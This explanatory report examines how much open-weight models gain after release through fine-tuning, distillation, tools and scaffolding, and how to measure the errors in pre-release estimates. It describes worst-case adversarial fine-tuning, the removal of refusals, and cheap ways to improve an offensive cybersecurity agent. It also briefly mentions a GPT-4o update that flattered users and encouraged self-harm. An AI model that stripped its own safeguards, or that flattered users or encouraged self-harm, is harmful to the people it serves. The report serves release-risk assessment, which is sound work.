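# How much open-weight models improve after release, and how far estimates made before release fall short

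## What is being compared, and what counts as an error?

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and alter because its parameters, or weights, are public. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that the model uses to turn an input into an output. Meta's Llama models, Alibaba's Qwen models and DeepSeek-R1 are well-known examples of open-weight models. People often call such models "open source", although most of their developers publish the weights but not the training code or data.

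Once a model's weights are public, other people can train it further, connect it to a web browser or teach it to imitate a stronger model. Its test scores may rise long after its developer has stopped testing. A developer deciding whether to release a model therefore needs to know both what it can do now and what others will later get it to do. The later ability is much harder to estimate, and few developers have tried to quantify it.

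### How a model is built, tested and released

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers build a model in stages. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, usually for weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but has not yet been trained to follow instructions, reason at length or act as an agent. Post-training teaches it these skills, for example through worked examples from a particular field or through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Finally, developers may add scaffolding, a program that gives the model tools, memory and a procedure for working through a task.

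These stages differ greatly in cost. Building a leading system from scratch takes hundreds of millions of dollars, and pre-training uses the most computing power. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the pre-training for free and can start on the cheaper stages. A model trained further in this way, on a smaller set of data or tasks, is called a fine-tune. One particularly cheap way to make a fine-tune is distillation, in which a "student" model trains on the outputs of another, usually stronger, "teacher" model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. It also says that since January 2025 progress has come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, both of which are open to outsiders once the weights are released.

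Developers and outsiders measure progress mostly with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them, and the score is usually the percentage solved. The score depends on the test conditions as well as the model, so a better prompt, a tool or more attempts can raise it without any change to the weights. Benchmarks also go out of date, and their questions may have been in a model's training data. A rise of ten points means ten more tasks solved in every hundred on that test, but not necessarily as large a rise in useful work.

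Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete its copy, which makes the model harder for casual users to get, but anyone who has already downloaded it can keep it or post it elsewhere. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast two of OpenAI's releases. After outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month when the paper was written. A developer can publish a corrected version of an open-weight model, but users can keep the old one.

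The developer of an open-weight model has to get the estimate right before release because, unlike the provider of a closed model, it cannot restrict the model afterwards if the estimate proves too low. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude that developers should assess what a well-resourced outsider could extract from the weights by fine-tuning. They argue that a developer has to consider a whole distribution of later variants, because people will not all use the same system.

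### What developers estimate before release

The usual pre-release estimate is the released model's own score. Developers publish it as a measurement, not a promise. But anyone who bases a release decision on that score alone is treating it as a forecast that later work will add nothing.

For a more demanding estimate, the developer does before release what an outsider could do afterward. It fine-tunes its own model to be as capable as possible in a dangerous field and measures the result. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, did this at OpenAI for gpt-oss in biology and cybersecurity. They objected that developers of earlier open-weight models had estimated possible harm from how often a model refused unsafe prompts, which describes only the released version. Using a worst-case measurement of this kind as a forecast requires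 the further assumption that no outsider will do much better than the developer's own team did.

The remaining approach needs no experiment on the new model. A forecaster looks at many earlier models, finds how their later scores depended on something known in advance, such as the amount of computation in pre-training, and uses that relationship to predict the new model's score. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected the scores of thousands of post-trained models and estimated, for each level of pre-training compute, the score that only about 2% of them exceed. For a base model trained with 10^24 arithmetic operations, that score was 54% on the hardest level of MATH, a test of mathematical problem-solving. They fitted such curves to one period's models and checked them against the next period's. This is a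 real test of prediction, but it differs from a developer publishing a forecast for its own model before releasing it.

Of these, the plain release score is by far the most common. Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models contain no results from tests in which someone tampers with the model, by fine-tuning or otherwise. As of March 2026, they knew of only one such model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarially fine-tuning it before release. A second case followed that summer. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes a fine-tuning study to draw out the worst-case capabilities of the company's Inkling models. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, which is not an estimate of how many points Inkling might later gain.

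Testing of closed models has been little better. Steven Adler (2025), in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, argued that only OpenAI, his former employer, had committed to testing versions trained for a dangerous task, and that its public reports didn't make clear whether it had done so. One commenter on the post recalled that when his team began testing models on dangerous tasks in 2022, everyone expected fine-tuning to become part of the process. Expert opinion has since moved further toward including it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats analysis under malicious fine-tuning as a requirement of worst-case risk assessment for open-weight models.

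Most of the record therefore consists of gains, which are differences between a score published at release and a higher one published later by someone else. A gain measures how wrong it would have been to assume no further improvement. Only a small part of the record measures the error of an explicit forecast, in which someone gave a number in advance for how well the model might perform.

### Post-release gain and forecast error

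Let R be a model's score at release, F the pre-release estimate, and S the later result, all on the same test. Then:

post-release gain = S − R

forecast error = S − F

Unless stated otherwise, S is the best later result obtained by starting from the released weights. A positive error means the estimate was too low. If the estimate is the release score, F equals R and the error equals the gain. If the forecaster expected some improvement, the error is the gain minus the expected improvement, (S − R) − (F − R), which can be positive or negative.

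As long as S means the best result so far, it can never be lower than R, because the released model is one of the candidates. An estimate that assumes no further gain can therefore be right or too low, but never too high. The average of such errors will be positive even if most models barely improve. It measures how much improvement later work found, and is very little evidence of whether forecasters tend to be pessimistic or optimistic.

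R should be the score of the best version the developer published at release. Many developers publish a base model together with a post-trained version, and measuring from the base model would credit outsiders with work the developer had already done.

An invented example shows how much the result depends on the details. Suppose a developer releases Model M in January with a score of 40% on a mathematics test. The developer's own fine-tuning before release had reached 50%, which it took as its worst-case estimate. Over the next twelve months, outsiders publish 200 derivatives of M. The best, which its makers distilled from a stronger model, scores 64%, a gain of 24 points over M. The assumption of no further gain was therefore 24 points too low, and the developer's worst-case estimate was 14 points too low. Each later row of the table changes one choice and keeps the others the same. On the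 general-knowledge test, the developer's own fine-tuning had reached 72%.

| Choice changed | Score at release | Later score | Error of "no further gain" | Error of the developer's own fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: mathematics, 12 months, best derivative, stronger teacher allowed | 40 | 64 | +24 | +14 |
| Test: general knowledge | 70 | 73 | +3 | +1 |
| Time: 3 months | 40 | 48 | +8 | −2 |
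| Derivative: the median of the 200 | 40 | 42 | +2 | −8 |
| Help: no stronger teacher | 40 | 54 | +14 | +4 |

The same model and the same estimate of 50% produce an error of +14 or −8, and nobody has miscounted.

The difference between tests has some support in real data. Zhang and colleagues found that base models already score close to the highest scores that post-trained models reach on knowledge-heavy benchmarks, but score far below them on hard mathematics and instruction-following. Their comparison starts from base models, so it includes the developers' own post-training and overstates how much outsiders can still improve the models. It still suggests where to look for large gains. Points on different tests are also not directly comparable, so researchers sometimes convert a gain into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same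 improvement.

A model's best score so far can only rise or stay the same, so any published gain is a minimum as of its date, and older models have had longer to accumulate gains than newer ones. Another commenter on Adler's post said the underlying difficulty is that the most capable version of a model does not exist yet at release. A forecast without a date can't be scored properly, because later improvements can make a missed prediction come true or overtake a successful one.

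Whether to count the best derivative or the typical one depends on the purpose of the estimate. For a company choosing a model to build on, the median is a fair guide to what ordinary fine-tuning achieves. Somebody worried about misuse has reason to look at the top scores, because a single strong derivative is enough if its makers share it. But the maximum grows with the number of attempts, and it reflects luck and leaked test questions as well as skill. Zhang and colleagues use the 98th percentile for this reason, having found outliers in every model family. Among M's 200 derivatives, that would be the score that only four exceed, say 60%. Suppose a trend in training compute had predicted 62% for the 98th percentile. Its error is −2 points. Comparing the 62% with the maximum of 64% or the median of 42% would not measure the error, because the trend predicted neither of those.

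The choice that people most often leave unstated is the outside help. Tse and colleagues distinguish four levels of actor:

- ordinary users, who run published models and bypass tools without changing the weights;
- skilled developers, who fine-tune on a single machine with public software;
- professional teams, who can retrain the whole model and build agents around it;
- well-resourced actors, with money, data and expertise comparable to the developer's own.

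We can infer little about one of these levels from an estimate made for another. Wallace and colleagues explicitly assumed an adversary with skilled staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not have built such a model from scratch. But the levels are not independent, as Tse and colleagues point out, because a strong team can publish its derivative and ordinary users can then download it.

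A stronger teacher is a form of help that may not exist when the developer makes its estimate. In the invented example, it accounts for 10 of the 24 points. The developer could have fine-tuned M thoroughly in January and still missed those points if the teacher came out in June. Allowing more time therefore usually means allowing more help, and only results from derivatives made without the new teacher can separate the two.

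### Newer models and unlocked refusals

The arrival of a successor is one of two sorts of improvement that look like post-release gains and need separate treatment. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the new model far surpassed the company's earlier ones on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from several benchmarks. The company credits changes at every step of training, including more efficient pre-training. Inkling 2 Small is a new set of weights, so its score adds nothing to the post-release gain of the first Inkling. Whether an improvement counts depends on which weights the training started from, not on the family name on a leaderboard. If somebody used Inkling 2 Small as a teacher to improve the first Inkling, that improvement would count, because the work would start from the weights already released.

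The other sort is a change in willingness. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal earns no marks, so a model may score low on a test of hazardous biology because it doesn't know the answers or because it refuses to give them. Wallace and colleagues recorded a score of 0.0 for the released gpt-oss on a set of long-form biology questions because it declined to answer. They also showed that further reinforcement learning could bring refusals of unsafe prompts close to 0% while preserving general ability. A comparison starting from that 0.0 would show a very large gain, much of it in things the model could already do.

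To separate gains in willingness from gains in ability, a tester needs a third measurement, taken after removing the refusals and before teaching the model anything new. Suppose Model M refuses 80% of the questions on a biology test and gets half of the rest right, for a score of 10%. With refusals removed, it answers everything and scores 50%. After training on biology, it scores 58%. Of the 48 points gained, 40 come from willingness and 8 from ability. An estimate of the harm a release could do should count all 48 points, since an outsider can obtain all of them, but a measure of how much the model's abilities grow after release should count only the 8. If a study reports only the 10% and the 58%, readers can't calculate how much of the gain came from ability.

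## How can gains on different tests be put on one scale?

Ten percentage points can be a large improvement on one test and a small one on another, partly because few tests use the whole range from 0 to 100. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, offers four answers to each question, so blind guessing earns about 25%. Around 6.5% of its questions contain errors, and the newsletter Understanding AI puts the highest score a model can reach without cheating at about 93%. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. GPT-4.1 gained only 3.8 points over GPT-4, while GPT-3 gained 11.5 over GPT-2, but GPT-4 had fewer than seven points left to gain.

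The same improvement in ability also raises scores more on some tests than on others. If a test's questions are all about equally hard, a modest improvement can take a model from failing most of them to passing most of them, but it adds only a few points if the questions range from easy to very hard. The research organisation Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve relating general ability to expected score for each benchmark it tracks, and some of these curves are much steeper than others.

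Percentage points are still the clearest way to report a change in score on one test, but they work poorly for averaging gains over several tests or deciding which of two models improved more.

### Log-odds

A simple correction is to convert each score to log-odds before subtracting. For a success rate p:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and p / (1 − p) is the number of successes per failure. A model that solves 80% of tasks has four successes per failure and log-odds of 1.39. A rise from 50% to 55% is a gain of 0.20 in log-odds. A rise from 90% to 95%, which halves the failures, is a gain of 0.75. A rise from 1% to 2%, which doubles the successes, is a gain of 0.70.

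On MMLU, the gain from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was 11.5 points, about three times the 3.8-point gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1. In log-odds, the gains are much closer, at 0.49 and 0.37. If the scores are rescaled so that 25% counts as zero and 93% as full marks, the log-odds gains become 1.15 and 0.92. But if the ceiling is 92%, the later gain becomes 1.20 and exceeds the earlier one. Log-odds gains near the top of a test therefore depend heavily on how many questions one believes to be faulty.

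The formula is undefined at exactly 0% or 100%. The usual remedy is to add half a success and half a failure to the count, which turns 0 out of 100 into −5.3 and 0 out of 1,000 into −7.6. A model that starts from zero therefore appears to gain more on a longer test. The score of 0.0 that OpenAI's team recorded for gpt-oss on long-form biology questions has this problem, in addition to being caused by refusals.

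Converting scores to log-odds stretches the two ends of the scale but doesn't correct for differences in steepness between tests. To compare a steep test with a shallow one, we need some outside quantity that affects scores on both.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, chose training compute as that quantity. Models generally improve on most tests as developers spend more compute on training them, so one can restate an improvement as the extra compute that would have produced it. The calculation has four steps:

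1. Train a model as efficiently as possible with an amount of compute C, and measure its score p without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same C, this time with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain, or CEG, is C′/C.

If a new prompt raises a model's score on a test as much as five times the training compute would, the prompt's compute-equivalent gain (CEG) on that test is 5. A CEG of 1 means no improvement.

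The third step is difficult because hardly anyone trains a series of large models just to find C′. Davidson and colleagues searched published results, rather than running their own experiments, for cases where a smaller model with the enhancement outscored a larger model without it. If the larger model took 20 times the compute and still scored lower, a model without the enhancement would need more than 20 times the compute to match the smaller one, but no one can tell from the published results how much more. Most of the figures are therefore lower bounds, marked with a ">" sign.

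Where no such pair existed, they sometimes drew a line through the scores of ordinary models and read C′ off it. One example is a verifier, a second model that rates proposed solutions to mathematics problems. Training the verifier on human judgments of every step, rather than only on whether the final answer was right, raised the score by 8 points. On the same test, using 200 times as much pre-training compute had raised the score by 20 points. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, an 8-point gain is equivalent to using 200^(8/20), or about 8, times as much compute.

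Such lines can also produce implausible numbers. Minerva was a version of Google's PaLM model fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific text. When it was combined with majority voting, in which the model answers many times and submits its most common answer, its estimated CEG on the MATH benchmark was 1,200,000. Davidson and colleagues called some of these estimates implausibly high, and their summary gives "> 2000" for the two mathematics tests involved.

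### A worked case: Toolformer

In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight model that they list at 6.7 billion parameters. The training data was ordinary web text into which they had inserted calls to five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translator and a question-answering system. They compared the fine-tuned model with the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had no tools. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-J took 1.5 × 10^22 operations to train and GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10^23, about 20 times as many. The fine-tuning added roughly 0.1% to GPT-J's training compute.

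| Test | GPT-J (%) | Toolformer (%) | GPT-3 (%) | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds | CEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDiv (arithmetic word problems) | 7.5 | 40.4 | 14.0 | 32.9 | 2.12 | > 20 |
| T-REx (missing facts) | 31.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 | 21.6 | 0.90 | > 20 |
| Dateset (questions about dates) | 3.9 | 27.3 | 0.8 | 23.4 | 2.22 | > 20 |
| Natural Questions | 12.8 | 17.7 | 22.6 | 4.9 | 0.38 | > 7 |
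| TriviaQA | 43.9 | 48.8 | 65.9 | 4.9 | 0.20 | > 7 |

Toolformer gained about the same number of points over GPT-J on the facts and dates tests, but its log-odds gain was more than twice as large on dates because GPT-J had started near zero. GPT-3 stayed ahead of Toolformer on the two question-answering tests, so the bound for those tests comes from the 66-billion-parameter OPT, which used about seven times as much compute as GPT-J. On questions in other languages, Toolformer did not consistently improve on GPT-J, even though it had a translator. Its CEG therefore ranges from 1 to more than 20, depending on the test.

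Some of these bounds are weaker than they look, because a comparison with a larger model is not very informative unless the larger model scores higher when neither has help. On the dates test, plain GPT-J already outscored GPT-3, 3.9% to 0.8%, so the same comparison would give it a CEG above 20 without any tools. On Natural Questions, it also outscored OPT, 12.8% to 11.4%. The arithmetic bound is much more reliable, since GPT-3 scored nearly twice as high as plain GPT-J and well under half as high as Toolformer. Even on arithmetic, though, GPT-J and GPT-3 come from different model families and were trained on different data.

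### The 2023 survey

Davidson and colleagues applied the same method to more than a dozen techniques, producing the first systematic record of what enhancements add after pre-training. They sorted the techniques into five categories: tools, prompting, scaffolding, solution choice (producing several answers and picking one) and data (making better examples for fine-tuning). The table below gives each technique's one-time compute as a share of pre-training compute, and its running compute as a multiple of what the model uses without the enhancement.

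| Category | Technique | CEG | One-time cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | > 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1% | 1× |
| Tools | WebGPT, which uses a web browser | > 13 on question answering | 0.01% | 1× |
| Prompting | A few solved examples in the prompt | > 26 on one set of language tasks, lower elsewhere | none | 5× to 50× |
| Prompting | Chain of thought, or reasoning step by step | > 9 on many tests | none | 10× |
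| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches through many attempts | > 10 on a coding test | none | 80× |
| Solution choice | A verifier that rates 100 answers | > 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200× |
| Solution choice | AlphaCode's selection of programs | about 6 on a coding test | 0.45% | under 2× |
| Data | Learning from a stronger teacher | about 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | 1× |
| Data | Minerva's cleaned scientific text | about 5 on science, > 67 on mathematics | 10% | 1× |
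| Data | InstructGPT | > 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.31% | 1× |

Most of the gains are above 5 and many are above 20. Epoch AI, which took part in the work, gives a typical range of 5 to 30 in its summary of the survey. The one-time cost was usually below 1% of the cost of pre-training and sometimes below 0.01%. Running costs ranged from unchanged to about 100 times the original, and were higher still for the verifier. These figures exclude human labour, which was not always small. The verifier trained on individual steps needed 800,000 human labels, which would take more than 1,000 hours at five seconds each.

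These techniques cost so little that people who could never afford to pre-train a leading model can use them. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommended a "safety buffer" between a model's measured abilities and the level considered dangerous.

The table is not a reliable forecast of post-release gains, though, because the survey mostly measured enhancements against models that lacked them. Developers now build instruction-following and step-by-step reasoning into the models they release. Outsiders can still add a new tool, use a better teacher model or let the model attempt each problem a hundred times.

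InstructGPT is the most extreme entry. OpenAI made it by fine-tuning GPT-3 on human demonstrations of following instructions, then using reinforcement learning to reward the kind of answers people preferred. Training on the demonstrations raised human raters' preference for the model's answers by more than a 30-fold increase in model size would have, and the reinforcement learning raised it by more than a further 130-fold increase would have. Multiplying the two gives 3,900. Davidson and colleagues call this figure overly optimistic, because the training aimed directly at what the raters were judging. On three standard language benchmarks, including the truthfulness test TruthfulQA, a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat the plain 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, for a CEG above 130. On many other benchmarks, it showed little or no gain.

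### Weaknesses of the measure

Several factors bias a figure such as "> 9" upward, even though the ">" marks it as a minimum. For each benchmark, Davidson and colleagues generally kept the highest CEG from the available pairs of models. The papers they drew on had usually been written to promote the technique, which gave researchers a strong incentive to report tests on which it did well. Some of the larger models had also been trained on too little data for their size, which made them easier to beat.

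Chain of thought is the only technique for which the survey contains a second estimate, and that estimate is much lower. The original "> 9" came from the PaLM models, the largest of which was undertrained. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with results from models they expected to be better trained, the CEG was between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests. On the eighth it was a meaningless 0.05 because the larger ordinary model had scored lower than the smaller one. The new tests also contained less mathematics, where step-by-step reasoning helps most, so the two estimates don't strictly contradict each other. But they suggest that the other single-paper figures could also shrink considerably.

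Even an accurate compute-equivalent gain (CEG) describes only one enhancement on one test at one size of model, and the gain may be larger or smaller for a bigger model. A calculator might improve a model's arithmetic as much as twenty times the training compute would, but the extra compute would also improve the model at most other things.

No one has shown that CEGs multiply when techniques are combined, so a teacher with a CEG of 10 and a verifier with a CEG of 26 may not give 260 together. Davidson and colleagues suspected diminishing returns but had too few studies to measure them. The best evidence in their survey comes from AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, whose developers added six techniques one at a time to a one-billion-parameter model. Together, the techniques raised the share of problems solved from 6.7% to 12.2%, although three of them lowered it slightly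 when added. The combined CEG was about 6, which is less than many single techniques achieved elsewhere.

For some tasks C′ does not exist. A language model that only outputs text cannot run a chemistry experiment or play Minecraft, however long its pre-training, while the same model inside a suitable program can do both. The improvement is large, but there is no C′ to divide by C. When more compute barely raises scores on a test, the CEG becomes enormous even if the enhancement is not especially good. This limits the measure where an open-weight developer would most like to use it, since agents are among the main things outsiders build.

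### Capability indices

An alternative is to estimate a model's general capability from many tests at once and measure gains in that. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted the following equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

score = σ(α(A − D))

A is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its steepness. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. This resembles item response theory, a method from educational and psychological testing. Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* defines a question's difficulty as the ability at which half of test-takers answer it correctly.

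Taking the log-odds of both sides leaves α(A − D). If a model's capability rises by ΔA, its log-odds on a benchmark should rise by α × ΔA. Dividing the log-odds gain by the benchmark's steepness, α, puts gains from steep and shallow tests on the same scale, which using log-odds alone does not do.

The units are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of the benchmark WinoGrande to zero, which gives GPT-4o a capability of 1.77 and GPT-5 one of 2.65. The public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, uses a more convenient scale and now combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. Its scale is fixed at 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5, according to the LessWrong post *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*.

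An index can measure an agent's gain without a larger ordinary model for comparison, as long as the benchmarks include tasks for agents. But using an index assumes that a single number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues found that some Claude models did better than their capability score predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images, and the LessWrong post uses four separate skills instead of one. The problem is worse for outside fine-tunes, many of which target a single subject. A fine-tune that doubles a model's biology score and changes nothing else will hardly move an index built from dozens of tests, even though the biology score may be the only one that matters for a release decision.

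Indices also become imprecise when models score near the maximum on the underlying tests. In a toy model from *A benchmark is a sensor*, another LessWrong post, the uncertainty in a model's index value grows from 0.75 points to 4 when the value is estimated from a benchmark score of 95%. Many fine-tunes have no index value because their makers publish too few scores. Ho and colleagues left out every model with results on three benchmarks or fewer.

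### Is training compute still a good unit?

Ho and colleagues also related capability to training compute F:

A = k ln F + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the training methods. The compute-equivalent gain for a capability gain of ΔA is e^(ΔA/k).

Their central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year, with a range from 1 to 50 times. This decline does not by itself distort the CEG, because b does not appear in the formula. If better methods make every model six times as efficient to train, the enhanced and ordinary models both benefit and the ratio between them stays the same. The comparison becomes unreliable when the models date from different years. If the enhanced model started from a base a year newer than the model it is compared with, a year of better pre-training could account for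 an apparent CEG of 6.

Uncertainty about k matters more. Ho and colleagues estimated it from three generations of Llama models and got values between 0.12 and 0.20, averaging 0.168. On their scale, o3, OpenAI's reasoning model, is 0.74 above GPT-4o. That gap is equivalent to about 80 times the training compute with the average k, 40 times with the highest value, and nearly 500 times with the lowest. The value of k may also change as models grow. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses methods that help little in small training runs and much more in large ones, which would make k depend on the amount of compute.

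Developers have become less willing to treat compute as a guide to capability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new records. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he argued that compute was no longer enough to indicate what a model can do. The CEG can still be a clear measure if the ordinary models used for comparison share one training recipe, but it becomes ambiguous if they don't.

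OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed pre-training loss as a better measure of progress. Loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pre-training loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, so it cannot measure gains from that stage. Toolformer was an earlier, small example of a gain that did not show up in prediction error. GPT-J had the same prediction error whether it was fine-tuned on text with tool calls or on the text alone, but the version with tools scored 40.4% on the arithmetic test and the version without them scored 9.6%.

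Loss can show that two models started from about the same point. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the difference due to reinforcement learning. Radar Digital reports the same pattern for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, came almost entirely after pre-training. Developers made these gains on closed models, with far more money than most outsiders have, but the gains show how much a finished base model can still be improved.

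Loss is also no more stable than compute as a common scale. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years. Radar Digital notes that measures of capability did not speed up to match.

For open-weight models, the CEG works best within a family trained with the same recipe at several sizes, because the larger models provide the comparison needed for C′. Most outside fine-tunes come with only a few scores and no such comparison. Their gains can usually be measured only in percentage points and log-odds, and it is worth reporting both along with the starting score.

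## How much do prompts, tools and scaffolding add after training?

The quickest way to improve a released model is to change how it is used, without changing its weights. Anyone can rewrite the prompt, let the model run commands on a computer or have it try again after a failure. The 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues mostly reported gains over models without such help, so it doesn't show how much a new scaffold adds to a model already trained to follow instructions and use tools.

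### Adding tools to a finished GPT-4

In March 2024 METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems carry out tasks on their own, published an early attempt to measure this. METR used GPT-4, a closed model, but could run the base model as well as later versions, so it could separate the effect of OpenAI's post-training from the effect of its own scaffolding.

The test had 195 tasks in 12 families, including programming exercises, repairs to broken servers, estimation problems and hard science questions. METR used none of the tasks while developing its agents. In its simplest scaffold, the model repeatedly chose between taking a step of reasoning and running a command. Later versions added web browsing, file editing, image input and reworked prompts. In the most elaborate version, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a copy of the model fine-tuned on 8,947 human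 ratings picked one.

| Model and scaffold | Tasks completed | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 base model, simplest scaffold | 5 ± 2% | | |
| GPT-4 of June 2023, simplest scaffold | 30 ± 6% | 25 | 2.10 |
| GPT-4 of June 2023, most elaborate scaffold | 38 ± 6% | 8 | 0.36 |

OpenAI's post-training produced the first gain, which was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent. METR's own work produced the second gain, of 8 points, which was not statistically significant. If we treat the two scores as independent, the margin of error is about 8.5 points either way, so the true effect could be anywhere from nothing to about 16 points. Only this second gain resembles what outsiders can add after release.

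METR gave reasons why its figures might be too high. It picked tasks it expected to be within its agents' reach, and included some task families only after a GPT-4 Turbo agent had solved at least one task in them. This selection exaggerates the differences between agents of roughly that ability. METR also spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, which probably inflated the 25-point gain.

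Other choices could have made the figures too low. The tasks did not focus on dangerous abilities, for which OpenAI may have done less training, and that would leave more room for easy improvement. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's online service, and it skipped obvious techniques such as training the acting model on human demonstrations. People who download an open-weight model can fine-tune it without such a service and can try the techniques METR skipped. The 8 points that one team got from a modest effort on a closed model are therefore a poor guide to the most that outsiders could get from an open one.

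A scaffold can also lower a score. METR ran two public agent programs, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct built with LangChain, on the same model, and both did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold. Someone who switched from AutoGPT to the simplest scaffold would have recorded a gain only because AutoGPT did so badly.

### What a small budget buys on an open model

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on an open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They tested it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent studies files or a program to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Their main test used tasks from a competition for high-school students. After removing ten unsolvable tasks, they used 54 for development and 36 for the final test.

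The study examined how far an attacker could improve the agent with eight hours on a single H100, a powerful data-centre chip. Renting the chip for that long would cost less than $36. The attacker could not use a stronger model or any outside information.

Their measure was pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. To estimate it, a tester runs the agent n times on the task and counts the successes, c:

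pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that k runs drawn at random from the n all failed. The tester then averages the result over all tasks. If an agent solves a task in 3 of 12 runs, its pass@1 is 25%, but its pass@3 is 1 − 84/220, or 62%. The agent is no better at any single attempt, and the higher figure is relevant only to someone who can try three times and recognise a success.

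With the original scaffold and at most 20 rounds of interaction per attempt, Qwen had a pass@1 of 58%. Within the budget, Wei and colleagues raised success by more than 40% relative to that baseline. This puts the final figure above 81%, a gain of at least 23 points or 1.14 in log-odds, which amounts to about eight more tasks out of 36. They compared five strategies:

| Strategy | What changes | Are the weights changed? | Result |
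|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | The agent starts afresh, up to ten times | No | Large gain, with less from each further attempt |
| Longer interaction | Each attempt may last up to 30 rounds | No | Large gain, but agents often get stuck repeating a command |
| Prompt refinement | After a failure, the model writes an addition to its own prompt | No | Largest gain within the budget |
| Workflow refinement | The model redesigns its own scaffold, using scores on the development tasks | No | Higher pass@1, with erratic progress and a high computing cost |
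| Self-training | Researchers fine-tune the model on its own successful runs | Yes | Higher scores from only 33 runs |

Prompt refinement beat repeated sampling, although it adds only one step per attempt, in which the model reads the record of its last failure. A risk assessment based on pass@k from plain repetition can therefore still underestimate the risk.

Self-training is a form of fine-tuning, not scaffolding, because it changes the weights. Five passes through the 33 successful runs improved the model's test scores whether it had one attempt or several. After ten passes, its single-attempt score (pass@1) on the development tasks was higher, but its attempts had become more alike and its scores with many attempts had fallen.

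Prompt refinement and repeated sampling require a clear sign of success and a way to start over. Capture-the-flag tasks offer both, as does cracking a password file on one's own computer. A live website may lock the account after a few failed logins, which leaves the attacker with only the first attempt. Wei and colleagues found much less room for improvement in that setting with little computing power, because the strategies that prepare the agent to do better on its first attempt need more of it.

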